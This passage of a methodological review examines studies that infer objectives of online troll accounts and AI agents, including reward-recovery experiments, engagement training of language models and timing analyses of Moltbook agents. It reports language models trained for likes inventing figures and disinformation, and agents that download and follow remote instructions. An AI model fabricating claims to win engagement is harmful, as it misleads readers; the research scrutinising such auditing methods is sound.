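The behavioural part of the claim is sounder. The method calculates the rewards from the accounts' recorded steps, so a classifier could not separate the groups this well unless their records differed. The most informative rewards were those for the states after a retweet or a reply, which suggests that the groups differ most when they have just received a response. Analysts can also test whether trolls act regardless of feedback without calculating rewards, by comparing how often they take each action in each state.

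But constant frequencies would not show that trolls are indifferent to engagement, since the agent in the bait example that valued responses wrote bait equally often in both states. Frequencies that change with responses would not show that trolls want engagement either, because the operator with the simple rule reacts to responses without wanting them.

The way the study counts time also affects the frequencies. Each step is an event in the log rather than a fixed unit of time, and "nothing" means that another response arrived before the account acted. If a tweet collects 50 retweets before its author returns, the model records 49 steps of doing nothing, so a popular account can look passive. The combination of no response and no action never appears in the data because it would leave no trace in the log, but the method still assigns it a reward.

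In *Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Geissler and Feuerriegel (2023) used the same method to compare bots with humans among Twitter accounts that spread pro-Russian messages after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They separated supportive from opposing replies, which gave four states and four actions. Of the 642 accounts with a bot score, about 11% were classified as bots. The estimated rewards were higher for bots after supportive replies and for humans after opposing ones. They conclude that support gives bots more incentive to act, while humans are more inclined to join critical discussions.

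This conclusion does not follow, because their reward is also additive. The difference between the rewards after a supportive and an opposing reply is the same for all four actions, including doing nothing. At most, this difference could mean that bots prefer the supported state, but this is again the kind of weight that a log may fail to determine. They report similar findings with other discount factors, but every version had the same additive form.

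### Comparing policies instead of rewards

Two studies of Reddit avoid much of this problem by comparing accounts' policies. Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025), in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how similarly users behave, regardless of topic. They examined 5.9 million interactions by 662 users from 15 subreddits. Nine of their model's twelve states describe the user's own latest contribution, such as a new thread or a disagreeing reply, and the other three describe a reply the user has received. The six actions are starting a thread, commenting on a thread's original post, waiting, and replying with agreement, disagreement or neither.

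A neural network assigned a reward to each state, and the researchers calculated a policy from these rewards. They measured the distance between users' policies, giving more weight to states the users visited often. Users of the football subreddit and of one for the video game League of Legends behaved alike, though they discussed different things. The policies fell into five clusters, including one of 25 users who mainly created threads and one of 124 "Disagreers", who often replied to disagree.

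Non-identifiability does not undermine these comparisons, because all rewards that fit a policy produce that same policy. But the inferred policy may only roughly approximate what the user did, because a reward that depends only on the state has 12 numbers, while a policy with 12 states and 6 actions has 60 independent ones. Yuan and colleagues checked that most users' policies explained their records better than 1,000 random policies. This is a weak test, because a policy that repeated a user's overall mix of actions in every state would usually pass too.

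They go further and describe the Disagreers as users "whose purpose seems to be to disagree with others". The cluster shows only that these users often disagree. They may enjoy arguing, care about being right or have learned that disagreement draws replies.

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) used the same states and actions to detect trolls. Its data covered 12,064 Reddit users and over 38 million steps of activity. Of these accounts, 99 came from Reddit's published list of accounts with suspected links to the Internet Research Agency. Each of 25 runs paired the 99 trolls with 99 ordinary users whose records were about as long. The study then tested whether a classifier could separate the groups using one of four descriptions of each account.

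The first and simplest description was a table of how often the account took each action in each state. The second was a policy calculated from an inferred reward. The third came from generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to produce steps that a second program cannot distinguish from the recorded ones, without estimating a reward explicitly. The fourth used text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise what the account wrote, instead of the sequence of actions. The table gives the median macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over trolls and ordinary users.

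| What the classifier received | Full history | First three steps |
|---|---|---|
| State-action frequencies | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Policy from inverse reinforcement learning | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Policy from imitation learning | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| Text embeddings | 91.2% | 74.2% |

Behaviour identified the trolls better than text did, especially in short records. Many trolls began by opening several threads in quick succession, while new ordinary users more often joined existing discussions. Inferring a reward did not help. Plain counting did clearly better than inverse reinforcement learning with three steps, but its half-point lead with the full history amounts to about one of the 198 accounts in a run.

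An even simpler method scored 89.8% on records of ten steps, against 89.6% for inverse reinforcement learning. It counted three kinds of action and the rough lengths of the gaps between them, ignoring their order. The trolls' habits were evidently unusual enough that almost any reasonable summary of them was enough to identify the trolls.

### Why good classification does not validate the reward

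Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone does not identify a unique reward, and their classification score cannot help to choose among the candidates. Their method infers a reward, calculates the resulting policy and passes only the policy's 72 probabilities to the classifier. Any other reward that fits the same policy would therefore produce exactly the same score. These include rewards for getting replies, for avoiding them and for writing threads with no interest in the response.

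The researchers chose their settings by how well the resulting policies separated trolls from other users. With other settings equal, the score barely changed between a discount factor of 0.9 (93.2%) and 0.95 (93.0%). But Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor can make an inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Choosing settings by this score is therefore sensible for detection, but it doesn't test whether the inferred rewards are right.

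Luceri and colleagues used the inferred rewards as inputs to their classifier, so another choice of rewards could have changed its score. A higher score would show only that those rewards separated the groups better, not that they were closer to the accounts' true rewards. The true rewards may even be useless for classification, because groups with the same rewards can behave differently. Suppose trolls and ordinary users all value a response at 1 and everything else at 0. The trolls' audience answers bait with probability 0.6, the ordinary users' audience answers it with probability 0.3, and both answer plain posts with probability 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise level of 1, trolls will write bait 58.9% of the time and ordinary users 52.2%.

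An analyst who uses the logarithm of each account's policy as its reward can separate the groups perfectly, given long enough records. This reward is wrong because it leaves out the value of responses. The true reward is the same for everyone, so a classifier that used it would do no better than chance.

The labels in these studies record who ran each account but not its objective. A classifier that matches them perfectly has learned which behaviour is associated with the Internet Research Agency. To validate a reward, researchers would need accounts with known objectives, or a change in conditions under which the competing rewards predict different behaviour.

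### Testing whether any objective fits

Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, tested whether any reward explains the data before looking for one, whereas most of these studies assume that one does. They used about 140,000 videos from 25,000 channels and treated the viewers of each video category as a single agent. The state is whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The six actions combine a high or low number of comments with a positive, neutral or negative balance of likes and dislikes.

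The agent in this model makes one decision per video, without considering later rewards. It observes the video's popularity imperfectly and incurs a penalty for learning more, which economists call rational inattention. The data must satisfy two conditions. First, no other action may have a higher expected utility given what the agent has learned, where utility is this model's term for reward. Second, the agent must not be able to gain by reassigning its attention strategies among different kinds of video. The method returns a set of utilities that meet both conditions, which shows uncertainty that a single utility would hide.

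Ten of the 18 categories, containing 90% of the videos, passed, and the other eight failed narrowly. The utilities predicted commenting behaviour with 83% accuracy, and Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on videos they see as popular.

However, passing the test is weak evidence of a motive. A utility that is the same for every state and action satisfies both conditions, as the paper prints them, whatever the data, just as a constant reward fits any log of a perfect maximiser. A category can fail the test only if the calculation excludes that utility.

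The preference for popular videos may also arise partly because a video with more viewers has more people who might comment. Hoiles and colleagues fit a curve in which the number of comments is 0.023 times the number of views raised to the power 0.88. On this curve, a video reaches 100 comments, their threshold for a high count, at about 13,600 views, which is close to the 10,000 views that define a popular video. Popular videos would therefore tend to have high comment counts even if viewers didn't care about popularity.

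### Labels, filters and what users saw

The troll studies rely on lists of accounts compiled from evidence that the researchers could not examine. Reddit named 944 accounts. Schneider and colleagues found no activity for 797 of them and dropped another 48 with fewer than ten interactions, leaving 99. Their classifiers repeatedly labelled three of these as ordinary users. The three mostly replied to others, and their posts contained no clear signs of a state campaign. Their operators may have used them as harmless-looking cover profiles, or Reddit may have listed them by mistake, in which case the classifiers' correct answers were counted as errors.

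Labels for automation are even less certain. Geissler and Feuerriegel checked their bot detector against a second one on 2,661 accounts, and the two agreed on only 62%, compared with the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The second tool is designed to detect a somewhat different kind of account, which explains part of the disagreement but also means that "bot" has no fixed meaning in the comparison. The labels for replies are rough as well. Geissler and Feuerriegel counted neutral replies as opposing, so their finding about humans and opposition may partly reflect neutral replies. The classifier that Yuan and colleagues trained to recognise agreement and disagreement was right about 68% of the time in tests.

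Filtering removed most of the accounts. Luceri and colleagues kept only accounts with at least ten posts of their own and ten interactions from others, which left 30% of the trolls and 0.17% of the other users. Geissler and Feuerriegel required at least five messages and five responses, and kept 0.8% of their accounts. The methods need records of some length, but requiring responses selects accounts by the feedback whose effect is being studied. The data would exclude someone who wanted attention, got none and gave up. They would also exclude a troll who kept posting without getting responses, even though such an account would be the best evidence of acting regardless of feedback.

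The comparison groups also came from different places. Schneider and colleagues drew their ordinary users from 15 chosen subreddits and included the most active members of each. The trolls' most frequent subreddit, r/uncen, accounted for 11% of their Reddit activity. Matching the length of the records does not remove differences in topic or community, so the classifier may have learned some habits of these communities as well as those of trolls. The trolls' habits also aren't unique to them. Half of the 99 trolls mainly created threads, but so did 25 of the 662 users in Yuan and colleagues' study.

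None of these logs shows what an account's user had read before acting. Yuan et al. and Schneider et al. also leave out votes, because public data do not reliably show when people cast them. In their models, a user who watches votes closely and ignores replies would look indifferent to feedback. The logs also lack any instructions the trolls' operators received, so a change of assignment could look like a reaction to the latest reply.

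Schneider and colleagues found that the trolls were most active between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which is morning in the eastern United States. They take this as a sign that the trolls aimed to shape the day's discussions early and reach more Americans. Those hours are also mid-afternoon in Moscow, during normal office hours.

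## Laboratory experiments: AI agents whose objective is known

The studies of Twitter and Reddit accounts could not check the rewards they inferred, because the researchers did not know the accounts' objectives. In a laboratory, a researcher can write the reward, train a language model on it, apply an inference method to the model's outputs and compare the inferred reward with the original. Several groups have done this since 2024, mostly with rewards for avoiding toxic language. Two other experiments trained agents to seek engagement and recorded how their behaviour changed.

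In all of these experiments, the known objective is the reward used in training. The model may have learned only part of it, or almost nothing if the training was weak. The experiments therefore mainly concern training on an engagement signal, which is one of the three meanings of optimising engagement.

### Recovering a reward against toxicity

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024, revised 2025), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The reward came from a toxicity classifier and was higher for text scored as less toxic, so the researchers knew the reward of every text.

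They then tried to recover this reward with maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that scores the trained model's behaviour as far above the alternatives as possible. The method works on pairs of texts, a non-toxic one representing the trained model and a toxic one representing the model before training. It computes each text's reward as a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the text inside the untrained model. It then adjusts the weights to widen the gap between the two rewards, with a double penalty whenever the toxic text scores higher.

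Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered rewards by using them to classify comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They report an accuracy of 84.15% for the small model and 88.52% for the larger one. Their breakdown of errors on 500 test comments, half of them toxic, gives lower figures. The small model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic comments but only 50% of the toxic ones, or 74.6% overall. The larger model's reward correctly classified 74.0% of the non-toxic comments and 95.2% of the toxic ones, or 84.6% overall, which is close to the "up to 85%" in the paper's abstract.

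These figures measure agreement with human labels, but the model learned from the classifier. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the classifier on 72.0% of the test comments, only modestly better than a reward that labels every comment non-toxic. The small model's recovered reward did exactly that in another run, and it agreed with the classifier on 64.2% of comments because the classifier labelled that share non-toxic. The comparison uses only toxic or non-toxic labels, so the recovered reward may match the classifier's finer ranking of comments better or worse than this suggests.

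Joselowitz and colleagues report a rank correlation only for a simpler demonstration, in which the model completes sentences such as "The neighbour is" with a pleasant or a toxic adjective. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40. Ignoring ties, the recovered reward therefore put 70% of pairs of texts in the right order. The true reward was about 0.5 for a pleasant adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one, plus random noise of up to 0.2 either way. If the correlation used these noisy scores, even a method that separated the two groups perfectly could only guess the order within each group and would score about 0.50, so the 0.40 should be compared with 0.50 rather than 1.

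The main experiment also seems to have used unusually favourable data. Joselowitz and colleagues describe drawing the pairs from 1,500 comments that people had labelled, and refer to "perfect demonstrations". The labelled comments appear to stand in for what a model would write before and after ideal training. Real training lowered the larger model's share of toxic continuations only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so its actual outputs before and after training would have differed little in toxicity.

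Recovery failed when the pairs came from training that had barely changed the model. The reward recovered from the small model classified every comment as non-toxic, and the one from the larger model identified only 18.4% of the toxic comments. The method infers the reward from the change that training made, so it would produce little evidence that a developer had trained an agent on votes if that training had little effect.

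### Different rewards that fit equally well

Another way to test a recovered reward is to train a fresh model on it. For the small model, training on the true reward cut the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the recovered reward cut it to 6.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. This shows that the recovered reward is useful for reducing toxicity, but not that it matches the true reward, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

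Joselowitz and colleagues saw this in their own results. They saved the small model's recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the saved versions classified about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80, but some gave toxic text large negative values while others gave non-toxic text large positive values.

Part of this difference is harmless, because a reward of 10 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text favours non-toxic text exactly as much as a reward of 0 and −10. But if the agent can also stay silent for a reward of 0, the first reward makes it indifferent between silence and a toxic post, while the second makes it prefer silence. The pairs contain no silent alternative, so they cannot show which reward is right. The size of the reward is also partly arbitrary. With the formula as printed in the paper, widening the gap between the toxic and non-toxic rewards always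 improves the fit, so the values depend on when the fitting stops.

All eight versions came from the same data and differed only in how long the fitting had run, so their variety shows what the data leave open. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because each version may reflect a different human preference. Their reading is unconvincing because the differences between versions don't show what different people want.

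### What the method had that a log reader lacks

The toxicity experiments had several kinds of information that a platform log does not contain.

| Available in the laboratory | Available in a platform log |
|---|---|
| Texts representing the model before training | Nothing, and usually not even the model's name |
| Answers to the same prompts before and after training | One post per situation, with the prompt and earlier reading missing |
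| The untrained model's internal representation of each text | The text alone |
| A known topic for the objective, with labelled examples | No labels, and the objective is the question |
| Single answers with no later consequences | Posts that draw replies and change later threads |

The internal representations are probably the easiest to replace, because an outsider can run any text through a public encoder. The outputs from before training matter more. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, explain why with a formula. Developers usually train a model to earn reward R while penalising it for drifting from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, x the prompt and y the response, the best policy under this scheme is

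π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the original model, π₁ the trained one, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives

R(x,y) = β log π₁(y|x) − β log π₀(y|x) + β log Z(x).

The reward is therefore the change in a response's log-probability from the original model to the trained model π₁, up to the scale β and a constant for each prompt. A platform log contains only a sample from π₁, so it doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour comes from the reward and how much from the original model.

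Suppose β is 1 and a trained account writes bait 80% of the time (log-odds of 1.39). If the original model wrote bait half the time, training favoured bait by 1.39. If it already wrote bait 80% of the time, training had no effect on the choice. If it wrote bait 90% of the time, training discouraged bait by 0.81. The account's log looks the same in all three cases.

Beigi and colleagues apply the formula without computing any probabilities. They collect one response from the trained model and several from the original model to the same prompt, then train a network to score the trained model's response highest. The scores correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or higher in every configuration. New models trained on the recovered reward were about evenly matched with the models under study, winning between 48% and 52% of comparisons. These results are much better than the toxicity classifications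 above, and they required only outputs, not internal representations. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy and don't claim to recover the exact one.

An analyst who knew which open model an account started from could generate the missing comparison. The analyst would also need the account's system prompt, because it shifts the posts too. Without it, the analyst would mistake the effect of an instruction for an effect of training.

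Even a perfect result would not resolve the ambiguity in the bait example, because a developer can produce the same rewards by favouring bait itself or by favouring the replies that a model predicts it will get.

The problem of separating reward from value returns when agents act over many steps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a model to the recorded actions of such agents, again using their internal activations. It assumes that each action leads to one known next state, which is unrealistic for a platform. It also compares actions by the inferred value of that state, which may differ from the state's reward.

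### Does learning from failures reduce the ambiguity?

Some of the same researchers later tried to narrow down the set of possible rewards. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) proposed giving more emphasis to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or barely separates, which they call failures. They train a second set of weights only on these failures, under stricter requirements. In the maximum-margin version, for instance, the preferred text's reward must exceed the other's by a larger amount.

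They prove that these requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit, and conclude that the method reduces ambiguity. The proof is correct but supports only a weak conclusion. In their theory a reward is a weighted sum of features, so doubling all the weights doubles every gap. Suppose a reward separates every pair by at least 0.8 and the stricter rule requires a gap of 2 for failures. The reward fails the rule, but the same reward multiplied by 2.5 passes it and ranks all texts identically. The rule therefore excludes small versions of a reward without excluding any ranking that fitted before. If the method also penalises large weights, the rule can favour some rankings over others, but that preference depends partly on the penalty.

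A smaller set is also not necessarily closer to the true reward. Patel and colleagues could test this because they knew the true reward, again a toxicity classifier. They collected 20,000 pairs of outputs from before and after training and measured how far each recovered reward was from the true one, ignoring differences of scale and zero point. On their measure, 0 is a perfect match and 2 is exact opposition. These are their results for a 410-million-parameter model, with the spread over repeated runs.

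| Method | F1 score | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with toxicity labels | 0.749 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Maximum margin, failures found without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
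| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

The versions without labels classified best, but the rewards they learned were furthest from the true reward. In the table, the maximum-margin version's distance rises by 24%, although Patel and colleagues write that learning without labels reduced the error by up to 24%. They also claim that variance fell, but the distances varied more between runs for all four new versions than for the standard methods. Only the versions with toxicity labels came closer to the true reward. Those labels contain information about the objective, which an analyst of an unknown agent would not have.

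This is direct evidence that a recovered reward can get better at classification while moving away from the true reward, a possibility the troll studies could only suggest. A recovered reward can also become more useful as it moves away. In another test, a model trained on a failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the true reward.

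The method also depends on informative pairs. When few pairs contrasted a toxic text with a non-toxic one, it did no better than the standard methods and sometimes did slightly worse. An account's log contains no such pairs unless the analyst constructs them.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) report a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They start with a broad distribution, which narrows with each of five batches of paired outputs. When they trained a model on the reward inferred from the first batch alone, it avoided toxic words by repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. Training on the rewards inferred after later batches did not cause this, and it reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

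But a narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong reward. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, so the distribution covers only rewards of that kind. They report that five successive updates gave a far narrower distribution than a single update, with similar accuracy. In exact Bayesian inference, splitting the same data into batches does not change the final result. If both versions used the same data, the extra certainty must come from the approximation. When the training objective was helpfulness, which is less clear-cut than toxicity, the trained model's answer scored higher under the inferred reward in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

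### Training a model to collect likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open language models for engagement and measured the side effects. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, have about 8 billion parameters each. Each model wrote two social media posts about every news article, with instructions to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 users from short character descriptions and chose which post each user would like.

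El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the post that most users preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what the users thought of both posts. They then tested the models on 1,024 new articles and repeated the experiment with users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

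Training increased engagement modestly in all eight cases. In the case with the largest gain, the trained Qwen model's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, 7.5 points above an even result. The share of its posts flagged for disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. This is the 188.6% increase reported in the paper's abstract. The next table gives the share of flagged posts in each case, with the engagement gain in percentage points in brackets.

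| Model and simulated users | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, character descriptions | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.4) | 4.79% (+7.5) |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% (+2.4) | 4.79% (+5.7) |
| Llama, character descriptions | 7.78% | 6.64% (+2.8) | 5.53% (+2.4) |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% (+5.1) | 5.66% (+5.8) |

Disinformation rose in only three of the eight cases, all with Qwen, and fell in all four cases with Llama. The measure also fluctuates without training. Each untrained model received the same instructions in both experiments, but its share of flagged posts differed by 1.0 points for Qwen and 1.9 points for Llama. The three increases, of 2.1 to 3.1 points, are larger than these differences, but most of the falls are not. The standard deviations in the paper come from checking the outputs three times, so they leave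 out most of this variation.

The language model GPT-4o counted a post as "disinformation" only if it contained a number or quantitative claim that was not in the article. In one example, the article gives the death toll as at least 78, and the trained model's post gives it as 80. This check would also flag a correct figure that the trained model remembered from elsewhere, and would miss a false claim without numbers. Human reviewers agreed with the check in 18 of 20 cases, but 20 cases are too few to show how often it errs when it flags only a few posts in a hundred.

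A second check was for posts that encourage unsafe behaviour. These became more common in five of the eight cases, but the changes were small. The largest change was for Llama, from about 10 posts in 1,024 to 14.

### Could side effects reveal engagement training?

If engagement training reliably left such traces, an analyst could look for them in a log without inferring a reward. El and Zou gave the trained and untrained models the same instruction to seek likes, so they can attribute the difference to training rather than the prompt. But an outside analyst would have no untrained version for comparison, and the rate of invented numbers alone would be misleading, because the untrained Llama model produced more of them than the trained Qwen model.

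The problem is worse when an account has few posts. Suppose an account has 15 independent posts about news, roughly the average number of posts per agent on Moltbook. At the rates from the first experiment, the chance of at least one invented number is 52% for the Qwen model trained by text feedback, 22% for the untrained Qwen model and 70% for the untrained Llama model. An analyst who treated one invented number as a sign of engagement training would wrongly flag most of the untrained Llama accounts and miss almost half of the trained Qwen accounts.

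Training for objectives other than engagement can also make invented or misleading claims more common. El and Zou trained models to win votes with campaign speeches and applied the same check for invented numbers. With the character descriptions, the share of flagged speeches rose in all four cases, including from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. Training for sales made misleading product claims more common in all eight cases. A log with many invented numbers might therefore come from an agent trained to win votes, or from one that an operator told to sound authoritative.

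Fine-tuning itself is another possible cause. El and Zou compare their trained models with untrained ones, but not with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen posts. Such a control would show whether the change came from the users' preferences or from training a model on its own writing.

The simulated users may also have encouraged the models to make things up more than real users would. They saw two posts without the article, so they could not notice a false number. El and Zou tested one model on people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 choices, but this test covered only sales. Experiments with chatbots on live audiences could test whether real users reward the same kinds of post.

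Side effects are more promising as evidence when the analyst can compare an account's current behaviour with its past behaviour. If the operator is known to have used the same model and prompt throughout, a sudden rise in invented numbers would be a reason to ask whether the developer had changed the training, but it would not show that the goal was engagement.

### When training history outlasts the objective

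In the experiments so far, each model had one round of training for one goal, but real agents may go through several rounds. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) offers evidence on how earlier training affects later behaviour. Tian and Rizoiu built simulated agents from 12 of the 20 state-backed Twitter campaigns in their data. Each agent chooses the emotion of its next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, and a separate language model writes the text.

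Some agents started out copying the campaigns' behaviour. Others had extra training beforehand, either for engagement or for another goal. Tian and Rizoiu then trained all three kinds for a known objective, either engagement or avoiding detection, depending on the run. The table shows the agents' approximate expected gain in reactions per post over an agent that kept copying the campaigns.

| Earlier training | Current objective is engagement | Current objective is the other goal |
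|---|---|---|
| For engagement | +45 | +19 |
| None beyond copying the campaigns | +6 | +3 |
| For the other goal | +5 | +3 |

Among agents given the same engagement objective, only those with earlier engagement training gained much. They retweeted about once a minute and with strong emotion, while the copies waited about ten minutes and were much calmer. When agents with the earlier engagement training were trained for the other goal instead, they still led by about 19 reactions, even though their new reward did not include engagement.

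An analyst who ranked these agents by engagement would therefore get their current objectives wrong, because the agents no longer rewarded for engagement ranked above two groups that were being trained for it. Inverse reinforcement learning could make the same error by treating a habit left over from an agent's earlier training as part of its current objective.

The formula for penalised training shows how this can happen. Suppose engagement training has raised an agent's share of bait to 80%, and a developer then retrains the agent to mention a product. The original model in the formula, π₀, is now the engagement-trained agent, and retraining preserves any of its behaviours that don't affect the new reward. If bait neither helps nor hinders product mentions, the agent will still write bait 80% of the time.

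The size of the effect is uncertain. Tian and Rizoiu estimated engagement with a prediction model rather than observing it, and the same model supplied the rewards in both the earlier and the later training. The agents with earlier engagement training may have learned to exploit the model's errors, in which case their lead would be smaller with real users. They had also had more practice at that goal, so the others might catch up with longer training.

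The comparison with the plain copies is also unequal because the later training penalised only the copies for drifting from the campaigns' behaviour. This could explain why they gained so little, but not why the agents trained earlier for the other goal gained only about 5 reactions, since those agents faced no such penalty.

The direction of the finding is plausible even if the numbers are not exact, because training starts from existing behaviour and changes only what the new reward affects. Someone reading the log would need to know an account's training history to tell an inherited habit from a current aim. On a public platform, this history usually starts before the log does, because the developer trained the model before the account first posted.

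## Observational studies: AI-run accounts on live platforms

In the laboratory experiments, researchers knew which reward had shaped each agent and that the agent had written its own output. On a live platform, they usually know neither. Much of the evidence comes from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, where researchers have studied who is acting through the accounts and whether votes and replies change what the accounts do.

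### How agents use Moltbook

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and uses a language model to carry out tasks. The owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file that explains how to use the site. According to *Form Without Function*, this file instructs the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at intervals. At each check-in, the agent downloads a checklist called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Registering takes a single automated request, after which a person confirms ownership by email and with a post on X.

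Owners add their own instructions. In *When Agents Talk*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) lists three main files, SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, which together set an agent's personality and beliefs, its posting rules and what it remembers between sessions. An owner could write "collect as many upvotes as you can" in one of these files, and no outsider would see it. Many agents also work as personal assistants or coding tools, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). For these agents, the public log covers only a side activity.

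Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The site is still running, and in June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had a verified human owner. Far fewer agents post than register. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), revised in October, counts about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

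### Li's timing test

An owner can tell an agent to post at any moment, so a given post may come from a routine check-in (a "heartbeat") or from a direct order. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. The data cover Moltbook's first fourteen days and include 226,938 posts, 447,043 comments and 55,932 agents. At the start of that period, the site instructed agents to check in every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent posting only on its heartbeat would post at regular intervals, and that a person's orders would make the intervals irregular.

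The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. Suppose an account posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 8 hours. The mean gap is 5 hours and the standard deviation is about 1.7 hours, so the coefficient is 0.35. A second account, with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 18 hours, has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 7.5 hours, so its coefficient is 1.5. Li counts accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and would classify the first account as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

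Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. The other 82% of agents in the data had too few posts to be classified. The 1,510 accounts that Li classified as autonomous make up 2.7% of all the agents.

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and they work poorly for agents that choose when to post. An OpenClaw agent decides at each check-in whether to post. If it posts with independent probability p each time, its coefficient over a long record is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its check-ins has a coefficient of 0.71, so Li's rule leaves it undecided even if no person ever intervenes. To fall below 0.5, it must post at more than three quarters of its check-ins.

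The schedule also changed during the study. *Form Without Function* reports that on 5 February Moltbook shortened the recommended interval between check-ins from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check-in for two days before the change and two days after it would have a coefficient of variation of 1.24, so Li's rule would classify it as human-influenced even though it had followed the recommended schedule exactly.

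Fast automated accounts can also have irregular timing. *Form Without Function* examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active near the end of its 40 days of data. By its cut-off of 0.7, 99 of them had irregular timing. Yet their median gap between actions was under four minutes, and the busiest performed 58,995 actions at a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which nobody could do by hand. Although these figures include comments, which Li left out, they show that software acting in bursts separated by long pauses can produce the pattern that Li attributes to people.

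### The shutdown as a check on the method

Li had no accounts whose authorship was known for certain, so the main check on the method was a natural experiment. A security breach forced Moltbook offline, and the site then reset every agent's access key. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first because somebody had to enter the new keys.

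This check has problems. Elsewhere, Li reports that the share of autonomous accounts jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains that heartbeat-driven agents returned before people did because they needed no reconfiguration. The two figures could both be right, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. If either order of return counts as confirming the method, the shutdown did not test it. The comparison figure of 36.9% also differs from the 54.8% that Li gives for irregular accounts in the full data.

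The gap left by the shutdown may have produced this result by itself. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for ten days, apart from one 44-hour interruption, has a coefficient of 1.09 and would be classified as human-influenced. Li describes removing only intervals shorter than one second, so the shutdown would remain in the calculation for any account that posted both before and after it. Accounts that came back quickly would often have such a gap, unlike accounts that joined afterwards. The high share of autonomous accounts after the restart fits this explanation, because Li calculated it over a short window that excludes the gap.

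Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times Li gives, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Elsewhere Li puts the start on 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. But Li also counts 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline with either start date. Li notes that AI tools did much of the analysis, that the study took under three weeks, and that errors may remain.

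Other signals do not support the classification. Li searched the posts for promotional language, signs of a completed task and forced talk about being an AI. None of these was significantly associated with timing (Cramér's V was 0.04, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one), and neither were the owners' X profiles. Li takes this to mean that timing and content measure different aspects of human influence. That is possible, but the timing test still lacks independent support.

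The paper's best-known claim is that none of six viral themes, among them AI consciousness and a lobster religion, began with a clearly autonomous account. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators. By Li's rule, 84.7% of classifiable accounts are not autonomous, so four chosen at random would include no autonomous account about 51% of the time. The originators' timing is therefore very weak evidence that people started these themes, although they may well have.

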